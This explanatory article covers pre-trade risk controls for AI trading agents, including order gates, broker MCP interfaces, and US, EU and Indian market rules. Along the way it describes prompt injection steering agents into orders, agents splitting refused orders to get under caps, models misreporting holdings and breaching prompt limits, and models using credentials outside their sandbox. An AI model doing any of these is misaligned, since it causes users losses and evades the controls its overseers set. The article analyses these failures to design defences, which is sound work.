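# Pre-trade risk controls for AI-driven order execution

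## How an order travels from a model to the market

A pre-trade control is an automatic check that can reject an order before it reaches a broker or exchange. Most of these controls were developed for automated trading systems, which send orders without a person entering them. These systems spread through financial markets in the 2000s. According to FIA's *Best Practices For Automated Trading Risk Controls And System Safeguards* (2024), a guide from the futures industry's trade association, trading firms, exchanges and regulators then spent more than a decade developing controls for them.

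In 2026 retail brokers began to accept orders from trading agents. In these systems an AI model, usually a large language model of the kind behind ChatGPT and Claude, chooses orders and sends them through software tools. A careful builder puts an order gate between the model and the broker. Every order must pass through this software, which runs the pre-trade controls. The controls mostly use old arithmetic, but they are newly difficult to build because the builder can assume little about the orders that will arrive.

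### What an order contains

An order is a short structured message. For a stock, it lists the ticker symbol, the side (buy or sell), the quantity, the order type, a limit price if the order type requires one, and the account that will pay for or deliver the shares.

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) defines the main order types in its investor guide *Types of Orders*. A market order trades immediately and is guaranteed to execute, but its price is not guaranteed and may differ from that of the last trade. A limit order trades only at a stated price or better, so a buy order with a limit of $50.10 can fill at $50.10 or lower, and may never fill. A market order carries no price for a gate to check, so the gate has to supply one from its own market data before it can calculate the order's value.

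An order can be valid in this format and still be wrong. A quantity of 10,000 is valid even if the user meant 100, and "sell" is valid even if the user meant "buy". An option is a contract that gives its holder the right to buy or sell an asset (100 shares, for US stock options) at a fixed price, the strike, on or before an expiry date. Options orders leave more room for error than stock orders because they involve more decisions. A stock order specifies a direction and a size. Wang and Saxena (2026), in *Unbounded Losses, Unchecked Inputs*, count five decisions in an options order: direction, strike, expiry, the volatility priced into the contract, and the combination of contracts in the trade.

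### From market data to fill report

Suppose a user has told an agent to build up a holding in a company whose shares trade near $50. The software around the model fetches current quotes, the account's holdings and perhaps some news, and puts them into the model's context, the text from which the model works. The model has no connection to a market and can only produce text, but the software treats text in a set format as a request to run a tool. Here the request is to place an order for 200 shares at a limit price of $50.10.

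Most brokers that accept agents take such requests through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that the AI company Anthropic introduced in November 2024. The broker runs an MCP server, which publishes a list of tools. Each tool has a name, usually a plain-language description, and a schema that specifies its parameters and their types. The user's AI application fetches the list, shows it to the model, sends the model's calls to the server and adds the results to the model's context. At TradeStation, a US broker, the tools include "get-balances-summary" and "get-option-chain-snapshot".

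Under the official Model Context Protocol specification, tools are "model-controlled", meaning that the model can find and call them without a person choosing each one. The specification recommends, but does not require, that a human be able to deny a call. It does require servers to validate tool inputs. A schema can check that the quantity is a whole number below a set limit, but it cannot check the order against the account's current holdings or the current price, so the order gate has to do that.

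The gate can pass the order, refuse it or hold it. A hard block is a limit that rejects an order, and neither the trader nor the model can override it. A soft block is a warning that holds an order until someone actively confirms it. A soft block adds very little if the model that wrote the order is also the one confirming it.

An order that clears the gate goes to the broker, which runs its own checks. NinjaTrader's *Pre-Trade Risk* documents this stage for a futures platform whose MCP server is in beta and trades only simulated money. The server first checks whether the account may trade the product. If not, it submits nothing and returns the status "blocked". Otherwise the order goes to the same risk engine that evaluates human orders, which checks margin (the collateral the trade ties up), order and position limits, and market conditions such as a closed session. An order that fails these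 checks returns "rejected" and a reason. An accepted order returns "ok" and becomes a working order, meaning it still has some quantity left to fill.

Even online investors have no direct line to the market. The broker decides which venue receives the order, according to the SEC's *Trade Execution* (2013), and the venue may apply yet another set of checks. FIA recommends a maximum order size at all three points, for different reasons:

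- the trader's limit keeps orders within the trader's own risk tolerance;
- the broker's limit holds a customer to what the broker settled on in a risk review;
- the exchange's limit keeps an outsized order from distorting prices for everyone else.

A user's own limits on what an agent may do naturally belong on the trader's side, though some brokers, such as NinjaTrader, also let customers set them on the broker's side.

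The exchange matches the order with sellers. Suppose 80 of the 200 shares trade at $50.08. The exchange sends a fill report with the quantity and price, the broker updates the account, and the agent's software picks up the change the next time it checks. This reporting can also fail. NinjaTrader's server returns "failed" when it cannot confirm an outcome, including for orders it stopped tracking after 15 seconds. Such an order may still be live, so an agent that assumes it failed and sends it again may buy twice.

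### Positions, working orders and notional value

A position is the amount of an instrument an account holds, positive if the account owns it (long) and negative if the account owes it (short). If the account in the example started with 300 shares, its position after the partial fill is 380, and a working order for 120 shares remains. Notional value is quantity times price, so the original order's notional value was 200 × $50.10 = $10,020.

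Suppose the user has capped the position at 550 shares and the agent proposes to buy another 100. A check that counts only the current position computes 380 + 100 = 480 and lets the order through. The gate has to include the working order as well. If everything fills, the account will hold 380 + 120 + 100 = 600 shares, which is over the cap, so the gate rejects the new order. FIA recommends counting working orders this way even when they are not immediately executable.

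Notional value also includes any contract multiplier. An option quoted at $2.80 covers 100 shares, so five contracts have a notional value of 5 × 100 × $2.80 = $1,400. A gate that leaves out the multiplier computes $14, so its dollar cap would admit orders up to 100 times the intended limit.

An order's size is harder to judge when a trader splits a large order (the parent) into smaller ones (its children) to avoid moving the price, because each child can look harmless by itself. Inskip (2026) found in *Best Brokers for Agentic Trading* that Webull and Moomoo already offer agents order types that do this automatically.

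### The families of control

The checks themselves fall into seven families:

- **Size** controls cap the quantity or notional value of a single order.
- **Exposure** controls cap what the account would hold or owe if the new order and the working orders all filled.
- **Price** controls include the price collar, a limit on how far an order's price may lie from a reference price such as the current market price.
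- **Data freshness** controls refuse to trade on quotes older than a set age.
- **Duplicate** controls attach an idempotency key, an identifier for one intended order, so that sending the order twice creates only one.
- **Mode** controls, or mode gating, determine whether a system's orders go to a simulator, wait for approval or go live.
- **Halt** controls include the kill switch, which stops new orders at once and usually cancels the working ones.

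Hardly any of this is specific to AI. FIA presents its practices as valid "regardless of the technology used", and includes AI by name. That seems right for the checks themselves, because a size cap compares an order's quantity with a limit, and the result is the same whether a person or a model chose the quantity. But the source of the orders matters a good deal when someone chooses the limits and decides what happens after an order is refused.

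### What changes when a model decides

A simple program might buy 100 shares of one stock when the stock's 20-day average price rises above its 50-day average, and sell them when the 20-day average falls back below. Anyone who reads the code can tell that the program should send only two kinds of order, to buy or to sell 100 shares of that stock. The gate's limits can therefore be tight, and any other order means the program has a bug.

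A language model can send any order that the tool's schema permits, including orders nobody had in mind when setting the limits. An order can also look ordinary but rest on a mistake. Inskip asked Claude to build an options trade that would profit if USO, an oil fund then at $127.66, reached $140 within two weeks. Claude pulled live data, compared two expiry dates and chose the later one, partly because it gave an extra week "for the same cost". But in this kind of trade, the extra week reduced what the position would be worth when the fund reached the target. Had the fund hit $140 on 13 August, Claude's position would have been worth roughly $6.30 a share, compared with $8.30 for the one with the earlier expiry. A size cap or price collar would not have stopped the draft order, because its form was ordinary.

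The same input may also lead to different orders on different runs. A language model assigns probabilities to possible next pieces of text, and the software usually picks among them at random according to those probabilities. Turning the randomness off helps, though small numerical differences between runs can still change the output. So a test in which the agent bought 200 shares does not show that it will buy 200 next time. A builder has to repeat the test many times to estimate how often the agent places that order.

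A model takes seconds to minutes to decide, or longer if it calls several tools, and the quotes in its context age in the meantime. A limit price that made sense when the model read the quotes may be a poor one a minute later, and none of the order's six fields shows how old the data behind the order was.

Many agents also read text written by strangers, such as news, social media posts and company filings. A language model cannot reliably separate information from instructions in what it reads, and attackers exploit this by planting text that steers it, a technique called indirect prompt injection. Wang and Saxena describe attacks in which the planted text reads like ordinary market commentary and the resulting order is legal. Tool descriptions and tool results enter the same context, so an attacker who can alter them can also steer the model.

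AI agents can also respond to rejected orders differently from rule-based programs. A rule-based program logs the rejection or runs a response that the programmer wrote in advance. MCP is designed to help models recover from errors, so it returns them as feedback that a model can use to adjust its parameters and retry. NinjaTrader tells customers that after a refusal an agent can resize the order, pick another contract, or stop and ask. This is usually helpful, but it also means that an agent whose order for 1,000 shares exceeds a 500-share cap may send two orders for 500. The agent need not intend to evade the cap, since splitting the order is a reasonable response to the error message. A cap on single orders therefore does little to constrain an agent unless there is also a limit on the running total.

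Machine learning came to trading well before language models did, and the older systems share only some of these traits. In *Agentic Trading*, a survey of 185 studies, Xia, You and colleagues (2026) contrast agents with conventional models that only predict a price or a return. Fixed code typically turns that prediction into an order, so the range of possible orders is known and a refused order does not trigger a new plan. Once trained, a conventional model usually gives the same output for the same input, often in a fraction of a second, whereas Xia and colleagues list latency among the main bottlenecks for language-model agents. A conventional model that scores headlines can still be misled by a false one, but the headline can affect orders only through that score. It cannot instruct the system to sell everything and buy something else. As with language models, nobody can tell from the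 older models' parameters how they will behave in conditions unlike their training data.

### Brokers open their interfaces to agents

Retail brokerage opened to agents in less than a year. On 22 December 2025, Tradier (2025), a US brokerage aimed at active traders and developers, announced an MCP server that could submit trades. TradeStation (2026) followed three weeks later, on 13 January, with a connection to Claude, although Inskip credits it with the first MCP server at a US broker. Robinhood (2026) opened to customers' own agents on 27 May, at first for stocks only and in a separate account. Interactive Brokers (2026) announced on 1 June that Claude could draft orders for clients to approve. By 2 November, seven of the 14 brokers Inskip reviews ran their own MCP servers, all launched in 2026. Charles Schwab was still running a limited trial in which the model cannot move client funds,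 according to EconoTimes' *Schwab Tests Trader AI Access While Barring Model From Moving Money* (2026).

These first connections suited people willing to set up an agent themselves. On 29 September Robinhood announced agents in its own app that take plain instructions such as "Buy $200 of Ford stock". *Robinhood just rolled out trading agents to millions* (Roberts, 2026) said the agents could reach roughly 29 million customers, though the rollout was still incomplete in early November. More than 150,000 customers had opened accounts for outside agents, and agents were transacting on the platform nearly 30 million times a day. If those accounts produced all the traffic, each would average about 200 transactions a day, so the count probably includes requests for data as well as orders.

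Independent developers were also quick to build options agents. Wang and Saxena found 215 public options-agent projects on the code-sharing site GitHub, 198 of them created in 2026. But 129 of the projects appeared in the two weeks around a single hackathon, so the growth is less broad than it looks.

Brokers differ over whether a person must approve each order. Robinhood warns that agents can misinterpret instructions and act on outdated information. It says it does not supervise or audit customers' own agents, and it leaves the risk of their orders with the customer. However, US law requires brokers with market access to do some checks themselves.

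## Which checks the law requires, and from whom

The US law is Rule 15c3-5, the Market Access Rule, which the SEC (2010) adopted because some brokers were letting customers' orders reach exchanges unchecked. An exchange identifies each member broker by a code, and brokers lent this code to fast-trading customers, whose orders then went straight to the exchange without passing through the broker's systems. The SEC illustrated the danger with an algorithm that malfunctions and sends 1,000 orders a second, each for 300 shares at $20. If nobody notices for two minutes, it will have sent 120,000 orders worth $720 million.

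The rule predates trading agents by 15 years but covers their orders without amendment. SEC staff wrote in *Responses to Frequently Asked Questions Concerning Risk Management Controls* (2014) that the controls must cover every order, whether a trader enters it by hand or a computer generates it. These responses give the staff's views and are not rules.

### What a US broker must check

The broker has to set a credit threshold for each customer and a capital threshold for its own trading, and refuse orders that would take the total past either one. The rule contains no dollar figures. The SEC expects the broker to consider the customer's business, finances and trading patterns, document its decision, and keep checking that the threshold still fits. A customer who connects an agent may suddenly start trading quite differently, which seems a good reason for the broker to review the threshold.

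The broker must also reject erroneous orders. The staff describe these as orders that exceed appropriate price or size parameters, individually or over a short period, and orders that look like duplicates. The limit over a short period matters for agents because they may split a refused order into smaller ones.

The regulatory controls require the broker to block any order that has not met the legal requirements that apply before entry, and any order in a security that the customer may not trade. The broker must also send its surveillance staff immediate reports of executed trades and restrict its trading systems to authorized persons. The last requirement is awkward to apply when a model is using the customer's account. A broker can presumably satisfy it by having the customer log in and grant the agent a permission that the customer can revoke. But this establishes only who approved the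 connection, so an order that the agent placed because of text planted in a news story would still arrive under a valid permission.

All these controls must be under the broker's "direct and exclusive control". According to the staff, this means the broker must be able to monitor them directly, and nobody else may be able to adjust them. The broker can use another company's software if that company is independent of the customer. It can also delegate some regulatory checks, by written contract, to a customer that is itself a registered broker, though it stays ultimately responsible for them. A private customer's order gate therefore never counts towards the broker's duty. The customer's settings also cannot loosen the broker's controls. Roberts reports that Robinhood lets users limit how much its agents can trade at a time, but a high limit does not excuse Robinhood from any check the rule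 requires.

At least once a year the broker must review whether the controls work and document the review. Its chief executive must certify each year that the controls comply with the rule and that the review took place.

All of the controls must be "reasonably designed" to prevent these problems, so a broker can let a bad order through and still have complied.

### Where the US rule stops

The rule applies only to brokers with market access, meaning members of an exchange or subscribers to an alternative trading system (a private trading venue). According to the SEC staff, it does not cover a broker that sends all its orders through another broker. When a retail broker does this, the broker with market access sets its credit threshold for the retail broker as a whole, not for each of the retail broker's customers. If that threshold were $50 million, an agent could mistakenly buy $100,000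 of stock without coming near it. The price and size checks would still apply to the order, but the firm that set them may know nothing about the customer.

The Market Access Rule also covers only securities. It would not govern an agent trading crypto tokens that are not securities, or one trading futures or options on futures through a platform such as NinjaTrader. The US futures regulator, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, has a separate rule that requires clearing firms to screen orders against risk limits.

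The Market Access Rule places no duty on a customer running an agent at home. It does not require the customer to have an order gate, test the agent or be able to stop it. Laws against fraud and market manipulation still apply.

This follows from the rule's purpose, which is to protect the broker's own finances, other firms and the market. An order ten times the size the customer intended threatens none of these if the customer can pay for it and it trades at the market price. That is the main reason for a builder not to treat the broker's checks as a substitute for a gate.

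### The European rules are more specific

In the European Union, the main law on investment services is the second Markets in Financial Instruments Directive (MiFID II). Under it sits RTS 6, a technical standard for investment firms that trade by algorithm, which the UK kept in its own law after leaving the EU. US law leaves the choice of checks largely to the broker, whereas Article 15 of RTS 6 lists five:

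- **Price collars** block orders priced outside set limits.
- **Maximum order values** cap an order's notional value.
- **Maximum order volumes** cap its quantity.
- **Maximum message limits** cap how many messages, such as new orders, changes and cancellations, the firm sends to a venue.
- **Repeated automated execution throttles** count how often a strategy has run and disable it after a set number of times, until a designated member of staff turns it back on.

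The throttle looks well suited to agents, because a person must step in before a looping system can send another order. The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), which coordinates the national supervisors, interprets these provisions in its *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026). It expects firms to run all five controls, as hard blocks, on every instrument they trade by algorithm. A firm may leave out a control that does not fit its type of trading or that duplicates another control, but must justify the omission in its annual self-assessment. Firms may not rely on the exchange's checks alone.

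Under Article 12 of RTS 6, a firm must be able to immediately cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders, including those from clients, at any or all venues as an emergency measure. RTS 6 calls this "kill functionality".

Article 16 requires firms to monitor their algorithmic trading in real time, with alerts within five seconds of the event. Both the trader in charge of the algorithm and an independent risk function must do this monitoring. ESMA does not accept the head of the trading desk as the independent function, nor the IT department, which in its view lacks the powers to challenge a trader. These rules are written as if someone inside the firm is in charge of each algorithm, but when a customer has connected an agent from outside, it is hard to say who at the broker that would be.

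### When trading counts as algorithmic

MiFID II defines algorithmic trading partly by its "limited or no human intervention". According to ESMA, trading is algorithmic if a computer algorithm determined any individual parameter of the order, such as its timing, price or quantity, even if a trader approves the order before submission. ESMA's reason is that the risk comes from the parameters, which approval does not change.

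This affects human approval of orders, one of the most common safeguards on agents. Interactive Brokers has Claude draft orders for clients to approve, and Robinhood offers approval as an option. Under ESMA's reading, a European firm that used a model to draft orders for its own trading would still need all the RTS 6 controls, even if a person approved each order. A model that only identifies an investment opportunity, such as a stock that looks cheap, is outside the definition of algorithmic trading, provided that the execution is not algorithmic either. A model that also fills in the number of shares falls within the definition.

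ESMA also says that an investment firm using a bought-in algorithm remains "fully and solely responsible" for complying with MiFID II and RTS 6. The firm must understand and oversee how the algorithm works and be able to suspend the trading without the supplier's consent. A firm that builds an agent on a model from OpenAI or Anthropic cannot transfer any of these responsibilities to them, but it can use a contract to get the information and assistance it needs.

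The requirement to understand and explain algorithms will be difficult to meet with a language model. RTS 6 requires compliance staff to have a general understanding of how the firm's algorithms work, and ESMA concludes that the algorithms should be explainable and that the firm must be able to explain how AI affects their decisions. A firm can record all of the model's inputs and outputs, but it cannot reliably show why the model chose 200 shares over 300. ESMA does not specify how much explanation would be enough.

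### Firms that give clients direct access

A firm provides direct electronic access when it lets a client send orders to a venue under the firm's own trading code. The provider's duties resemble those in the US. It must vet clients beforehand and run its own pre-trade controls on all their orders, separately from any that the clients run. Only the provider may set or change the parameters of its controls. If the client is not an investment firm under MiFID II, ESMA holds the provider solely responsible for the client's compliance.

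A retail broker's agent interface is usually not direct electronic access. A 2017 EU regulation that supplements MiFID II excludes clients who cannot control the exact fraction of a second at which their order enters the venue. Customers of ordinary online brokers do not have that control, and neither does an agent connected to the same broker through an MCP server.

The broker may still be subject to RTS 6 for another reason. Where one market participant's algorithm initiates an order and another firm executes it, ESMA treats the executing firm as engaging in algorithmic trading. If only one of the two is an investment firm, that firm is responsible. On a broad reading, a broker would be responsible under RTS 6 for orders from its customers' agents. But ESMA's examples involve businesses, and it does not discuss private individuals who use agents. The briefing is also non-binding, although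 ESMA encourages national supervisors to use it in inspections.

ESMA expects even firms that do no algorithmic trading to have controls against erroneous orders, such as price collars, maximum order sizes and warnings about old data feeds. It bases this on the general duties of investment firms under MiFID II. A broker that fell outside RTS 6 through this gap would therefore escape only the detailed rules on testing and monitoring and the obligation to run the specific controls in Article 15.

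### The EU AI Act adds little

The AI Act sorts AI systems by risk and places its heaviest duties on those with listed high-risk uses. ESMA notes that algorithmic trading is not on the list, though the list is reviewed annually. A trading system that interacts directly with people, such as a chat-based agent, may still count as limited-risk. The Act's transparency duties would then apply, chiefly the duty to make sure people know they are dealing with an AI system.

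None of this sets limits on orders. MiFID II and RTS 6 do not specifically address AI, so in the EU the checks on a model's orders come from rules that legislators wrote for conventional algorithms. ESMA recommends that firms cover their use of AI in the annual self-assessment that RTS 6 already requires.

### How regulators have responded to agents

US regulators have so far mostly restated existing duties. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the self-regulatory body for US brokers, discussed the risks of AI agents for the first time in its annual oversight report of December 2025, according to Debevoise's *FINRA’s 2026 Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025). In a January 2026 post on FINRA's website, *Emerging Trend in GenAI*, Greg Ruppert listed six types of agent that brokers were beginning to explore, including the "trade execution agent", which analyses markets, generates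 strategies and executes transactions. The risks he listed included agents that act beyond the user's intended authority and multi-step reasoning that is hard to audit. The post created no new requirements, and FINRA holds that its rules are technology-neutral and already apply.

FINRA became more specific in its latest oversight report on 7 December 2026. According to *FINRA oversight report puts AI agents, private credit under scrutiny* (Almazora, 2026), the report suggests that firms give agents narrow system access, keep detailed logs of their activity, establish clear authority to shut them down, and give them no access to trading, payment or account-modification systems.

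That last suggestion seems at odds with the agent interfaces that brokers launched during the year, which are largely meant for placing trades. FINRA probably means agents that firms use in their own work, such as an assistant that processes documents and does not need to trade. If so, the suggestion does not apply to a customer's own agent. It is less clear whether the advice covers an agent that the broker itself hosts, like those Robinhood launched in September.

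On 23 June 2026, seven Democrats on the House Financial Services Committee, led by Foster and Sherman (2026), sent the SEC 13 questions about customers' AI agents. They asked whether the SEC had required or recommended order-size limits, position limits or trade approval for agents, and whether it had assessed the risk of agents acting on outdated information or planted instructions. They also asked when an agent or its developer would have to register as a broker or adviser, and what liability developers bear. The most important question for pre-trade controls is whether a customer's use of a third-party agent changes any of the broker's obligations. Robinhood describes connected agents as third-party tools. Finder's *Is agentic trading safe?* (2026) explains that the lawmakers worry this label could let platforms sidestep normal investor protections.

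The lawmakers requested answers by 31 July. The blog post *Why Is the SEC So Silent About Agentic Trading?* (elmerdata.ai, 2026) reports that a search on 13 August found no public reply. The lack of one may not mean much, since the letter was a request from minority-party members, and agencies often answer such letters late, privately or never.

SEC Chairman Paul Atkins came closest to answering this a month before the letter, when he said in *Remarks by Chairman Atkins on AI Innovation, Capital Markets, and Regulatory Flexibility* that firms "remain responsible for the outcomes of the tools that they deploy". By that standard, a broker is responsible when it uses an agent to trade for itself. But as elmerdata.ai points out, the statement does not settle who is responsible when the broker provides the account, a developer provides the model and the customer connects the two, because it is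 unclear which of them deployed the tool.

India has gone further than the US or the EU in writing rules for retail customers who trade by algorithm. A February 2025 circular from its markets regulator, the Securities and Exchange Board of India (SEBI), lets them do so through their brokers' interfaces under several conditions. Each algorithmic order must carry an identifier from the exchange so that the exchange can trace it. A company that supplies algorithms must register with the exchange and acts as the broker's legal agent, which makes the broker responsible as principal. Customers who write their own algorithms must register them through the broker if they send orders faster than a set rate.

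SEBI wrote this framework with conventional programs in mind. It distinguishes algorithms whose logic users can see and replicate from "black boxes", whose suppliers face extra duties. A language-model agent looks much more like a black box, even to the customer who wrote its instructions. In November 2026 SEBI's chairman said its forthcoming AI guidelines would require disclosure, accountability and human supervision of critical decisions, according to IANS's *SEBI to issue AI usage guidelines for capital markets* (2026).

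### One wrong order under each regime

Suppose a customer tells an agent to buy $2,000 of a stock that trades at $50, or 40 shares. The agent confuses dollars with shares and orders 2,000 shares, worth $100,000. The account holds $120,000 in cash, enough to cover the order, which fills at about $50. By the time the customer looks, the price has fallen to $47. The loss is $6,000, compared with $120 on the intended trade. Finder's *What happens to your money if your AI trading agent makes a mistake* (2026) reports a similar mistake, in which a trading bot sent someone $250,000 instead of a small tip.

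In the US, the broker has probably done nothing wrong. The order was within the customer's means, the price was normal, and 2,000 shares is a normal order size for most listed companies. Exchanges can cancel erroneous trades, but generally only when the price was far from the market. If the agent came from outside the broker, the broker's terms probably leave the loss with the customer, as Robinhood's do. The customer could try to recover the loss from the agent's developer, but the SEC has not publicly said whether developers have any liability under securities law.

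The broker's position would be worse if the order had been for two million shares or its limit price had been $500. Controls that let such an order through would be hard to defend as reasonably designed, and the SEC could penalise whichever broker had market access. A penalty would not repay the customer, who would need to bring a separate claim.

It would also matter if the broker had hosted the agent. According to Roberts, Robinhood holds that hosting an agent is not financial advice, and that acting on the agent's suggestions is like acting on suggestions from the internet or a friend. That argument does not fit this case very well, because the customer had already chosen the stock and the software got the quantity wrong. Atkins's principle seems to make the broker responsible here, but it comes from a speech rather than a rule, and Roberts describes the legal liability as unclear.

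In the EU, the broker would answer to its national supervisor for its controls. RTS 6 would apply if ESMA's statement about executing firms extends to private customers, and the general duties of investment firms would apply if it does not. Neither the customer nor the model's developer would have duties under RTS 6, unless the developer was an investment firm. But a maximum order value that suits all the broker's customers would probably allow an order for $100,000. Whether the customer could recover the $6,000 would then depend on the broker's terms and national contract law.

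In India, who is responsible depends on where the AI agent came from. If a registered supplier provided it through the broker, the broker would be responsible for the supplier as its principal. If the customer built it, the exchange could trace the order, but the customer would have a much weaker claim against anyone else.

A $5,000 cap on single orders would have stopped the mistake, but none of the three regimes requires a cap that low.

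## Placing the checks outside the model

A user who wants to cap an agent's orders at $5,000 can put the cap in the prompt, the instructions the model reads before it decides. A second model can also review each order for breaches. Or ordinary code between the model and the broker can calculate each order's value and refuse anything above $5,000. The location of the cap determines whether it still holds when the model makes a mistake, and who can change it.

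### Limits in the prompt

The prompt is the easiest place to put a limit. A user can write one in a minute, including rules that would be hard to program, such as "don't buy a stock just because it jumped this morning". The model can also take a limit in the prompt into account when planning. If the prompt caps orders at $5,000, the model can start by looking for a trade of that size instead of proposing one for $8,000 and having to start again.

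One published claim that models ignore risk limits in their prompts rests on little evidence. *Beyond Forecasting* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent built for prediction markets, where contracts pay out if a stated event happens. Its risk checks were kept in code, partly because, according to the paper, models in an earlier experiment "frequently ignored" risk guidance in prompts. That experiment, *Prediction Arena* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), gave six models $10,000 each to trade on the prediction market Kalshi for 57 days. The prompts contained guidance on risk and position sizes, and code capped each market at 15% of the account. All six models lost money, between 16% and 31%. But Zhang and colleagues did not measure how often the models followed the guidance. They attribute the results mainly to the accuracy of the models' predictions, and a model that sizes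 every bet sensibly can still lose money if it predicts badly.

*LiveMACE* (Zhao, Fu and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence. It tested five models for 30 days on simulated accounts at live stock and cryptocurrency prices. The models were given the rules in the prompt, told never to break the hard ones, and required to write a compliance check before each trade. A program then compared their actions with the rules. The models complied with every applicable hard rule in 61% (Qwen3-Max) to 89% (Gemini 3.1 Pro) of their decision rounds.

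The models most often broke the rule capping any one asset at 15% of the account. GPT-5.4 broke it 31 times per 100 decisions and Qwen3-Max 36 times. Usually their reasoning took the cap into account but got the arithmetic wrong. On 5 May, GPT-5.4's reasoning put the cryptocurrency Solana at about 13.66% of its account and concluded that buying another $600 would keep it below 15%. The account was worth a little over $10,000, so $600 was nearly 6% of it, and the purchase would bring the total to 19.44%. Two hours later the model ordered another $900, for a total of 28.04%.

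These figures somewhat overstate how often the models placed bad orders. Some breaches occurred because prices moved after a trade, and at least one involved an order that never appeared in the account's records. The prompt also called profit the model's "primary mission", which may have encouraged it to trade close to the limits. Newer models probably do this arithmetic better.

Models may also follow simpler rules more reliably. Naja, Odtallah and colleagues (2026), in *The Control Layer Behind Rule-Following Agents Trading Across Market Conditions*, report on four agents run by their own company, Hygentra. The agents' prompts set a maximum of five open positions, and 23 of 24 runs stayed within it. Counting to five is much easier than calculating a percentage of a changing account. But the agents also ran inside software with its own controls, so the prompts may not fully explain the result.

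Indirect prompt injection can mislead even a model that is good at arithmetic, for example if text planted in a news story contradicts the limit in the prompt.

### A second model as reviewer

A reviewer model reads the proposed order and approves or refuses it. It is useful mainly because it can judge things that are very hard to put into code. If a user asks for $200 of Ford and the agent orders $200 of General Motors, a size cap won't block the order, but a reviewer can compare it with the request. A reviewer might also have flagged that the later expiry in Claude's USO trade made the position worth less at the target price.

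However, a reviewer can make the same mistakes as the agent, especially if both are the same model. If the reviewer reads the same news as the agent, planted text can mislead both. A builder can reduce this risk by showing the reviewer only the user's request, the order and the broker's account data.

Retries are another problem. If a reviewer caught 95% of bad orders and its errors were independent, an agent that submitted 20 variations on a bad order would have about a 64% chance (1 − 0.95²⁰) of getting at least one through. Code that compares an order with a cap rejects every order over the cap, however many times the agent tries.

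There is little direct evidence on how well reviewers block bad orders. Zhao and colleagues used three models as auditors, but only to grade how well the agents had explained their compliance. The researchers gave the auditors the program's findings as the correct answers. The auditors broadly agreed on which agents were better, but their scores for Gemini 3.1 Pro ranged from 0.65 to 0.88 out of 1.

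In another part of the experiment, a manager model could consult specialists, including a critic assigned to find reasons to veto the trade. All four models with usable results had larger maximum drawdowns (falls from a peak in account value) than when they worked alone. This was not a clean test of a reviewer either, because the manager did not have to consult the critic and the set-up changed several other things at once. It does suggest that a reviewer needs the power to stop an order, since a manager can trade despite an objection.

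*Type-Checked Compliance* (Rashie, 2026) argues that a model used as a filter cannot satisfy the US Market Access Rule, because it could always miss an order it should block. That seems too strong, since the rule requires only "reasonably designed" controls. But a model that reviews orders is a poor substitute for a numerical limit enforced in code. It works better as an additional check that can refuse orders the code would have passed but cannot approve orders the code has refused.

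### Limits in code

Nandi, Bose and colleagues (2026) directly compared a prompt with code in *TradeGauntlet*. They had Claude Sonnet 5.5 act as a market maker, a trader that offers to both buy and sell, in a simulated market. They counted the sessions in which a new order from the model traded with one of its earlier orders. Such self-matches can create a false impression of market activity.

With no safeguard, Sonnet matched with itself in 10 of 30 sessions. A one-sentence conduct reminder in the prompt reduced this to 2 of 30, and a gate in code reduced it to 0 of 30. The gate's result was certain in advance because it rejected exactly the orders that the researchers were counting. The reminder's result is more informative because it prevented most of the self-matching without detectably harming Sonnet's trading. The smaller Claude Haiku 5.5 rarely matched with itself anyway, and the reminder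 reduced its trading without a detectable benefit.

The gate also reduced Sonnet's completed two-sided trading by about 15%. Of the gate's 89 rejections, 63 came from a limit on how many price levels the model could quote at once, and only 16 from the rule against self-matching. So most of the reduction probably came from the price-level limit, which was unrelated to the self-matching problem the gate solved.

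Code can only enforce rules that someone has thought of and can state exactly, so some harmful orders will pass every check. Code can also contain bugs, but it is the best of the three options for any check that reduces to comparing numbers. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026) recommends hard-coding loss limits per instrument, sector and day so that a model's output cannot override them. The user should still state the limits in the prompt so that the model wastes less time on orders the gate would refuse.

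### How the gate handles an order

Take the earlier example of an account that holds 380 shares, has a working order for 120 more and has a cap of 550. The agent proposes to buy another 100. A well-designed gate processes the proposal in seven steps:

1. The gate parses the order against a strict format that gives each of its six fields a fixed type. If it cannot parse the message, it sends nothing. It should not try to repair the order, because a quantity written as "1.000" could mean one share or a thousand. In Nandi and colleagues' simulations, about 7% of Haiku's sessions and 8% of Sonnet's contained a reply that the software could not parse. The simulator treated each as a decision to do nothing.
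2. It rejects fields and instruments it does not recognise. An unexpected field might mean something to the broker, such as permission to trade outside normal hours. The gate then builds a new order from the fields it has checked, so nothing else in the model's message reaches the broker. For instruments it uses a list of permitted ones, as Wang and colleagues do.
3. It gets the position, working orders and cash from the broker, never from the model. In one of Zhao and colleagues' rounds, DeepSeek-V3.2 reported that two holdings had exceeded the 15% cap and sold part of each to fix this, when neither had. Broker data can also lag, so the gate adds any orders it has sent that do not yet appear there.
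4. It runs its checks in a fixed order, so the same proposal in the same circumstances always gets the same result and the same reason. It also handles one proposal at a time. The account in the example has room for 50 more shares. If two orders for 50 arrived together and the gate checked both before recording either, it would pass both and the total could reach 600.
5. It rejects the order if any limit or input is missing. If nobody has set a cap for an instrument, the cap is zero rather than infinite.
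6. It tells the model why it refused: the position could reach 600 shares and the maximum is 550. The model can then propose 50.
7. It logs the proposal, the data and limits it used, the result and the broker's response, in a record that the agent cannot edit.

Step 5 is easy to get wrong. Data software often represents a missing price as NaN ("not a number"), and in most programming languages NaN is neither greater than 5,000 nor less than or equal to it. A check that rejects orders worth more than $5,000 will therefore pass an order whose value is NaN, while a check that accepts only orders worth $5,000 or less will stop it.

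A gate that rejects orders when data is missing will block sell orders if the broker's data feed fails while prices are falling. It should still allow cancellations, which cannot increase a position, and the user should have a way to close positions directly with the broker.

The reason in step 6 also makes it easier for an agent to split its order into pieces that pass. Hiding the reason would make honest mistakes harder to correct and would not help much, since an agent could find the limit by trial and error.

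### Who holds the keys and the settings

A gate works only if the model can't reach the broker without it. Brokers identify a program by a credential, such as an API key or login token, and any program with that credential can trade. The gate should therefore be the only software that holds it. In tests that Anthropic reported in November 2026, its models sometimes used credentials or files from outside the sandbox that was supposed to contain them. A model may do this without malice. If the gate keeps rejecting an order and there is a key in a nearby file, using the key may seem like a reasonable way to finish the task.

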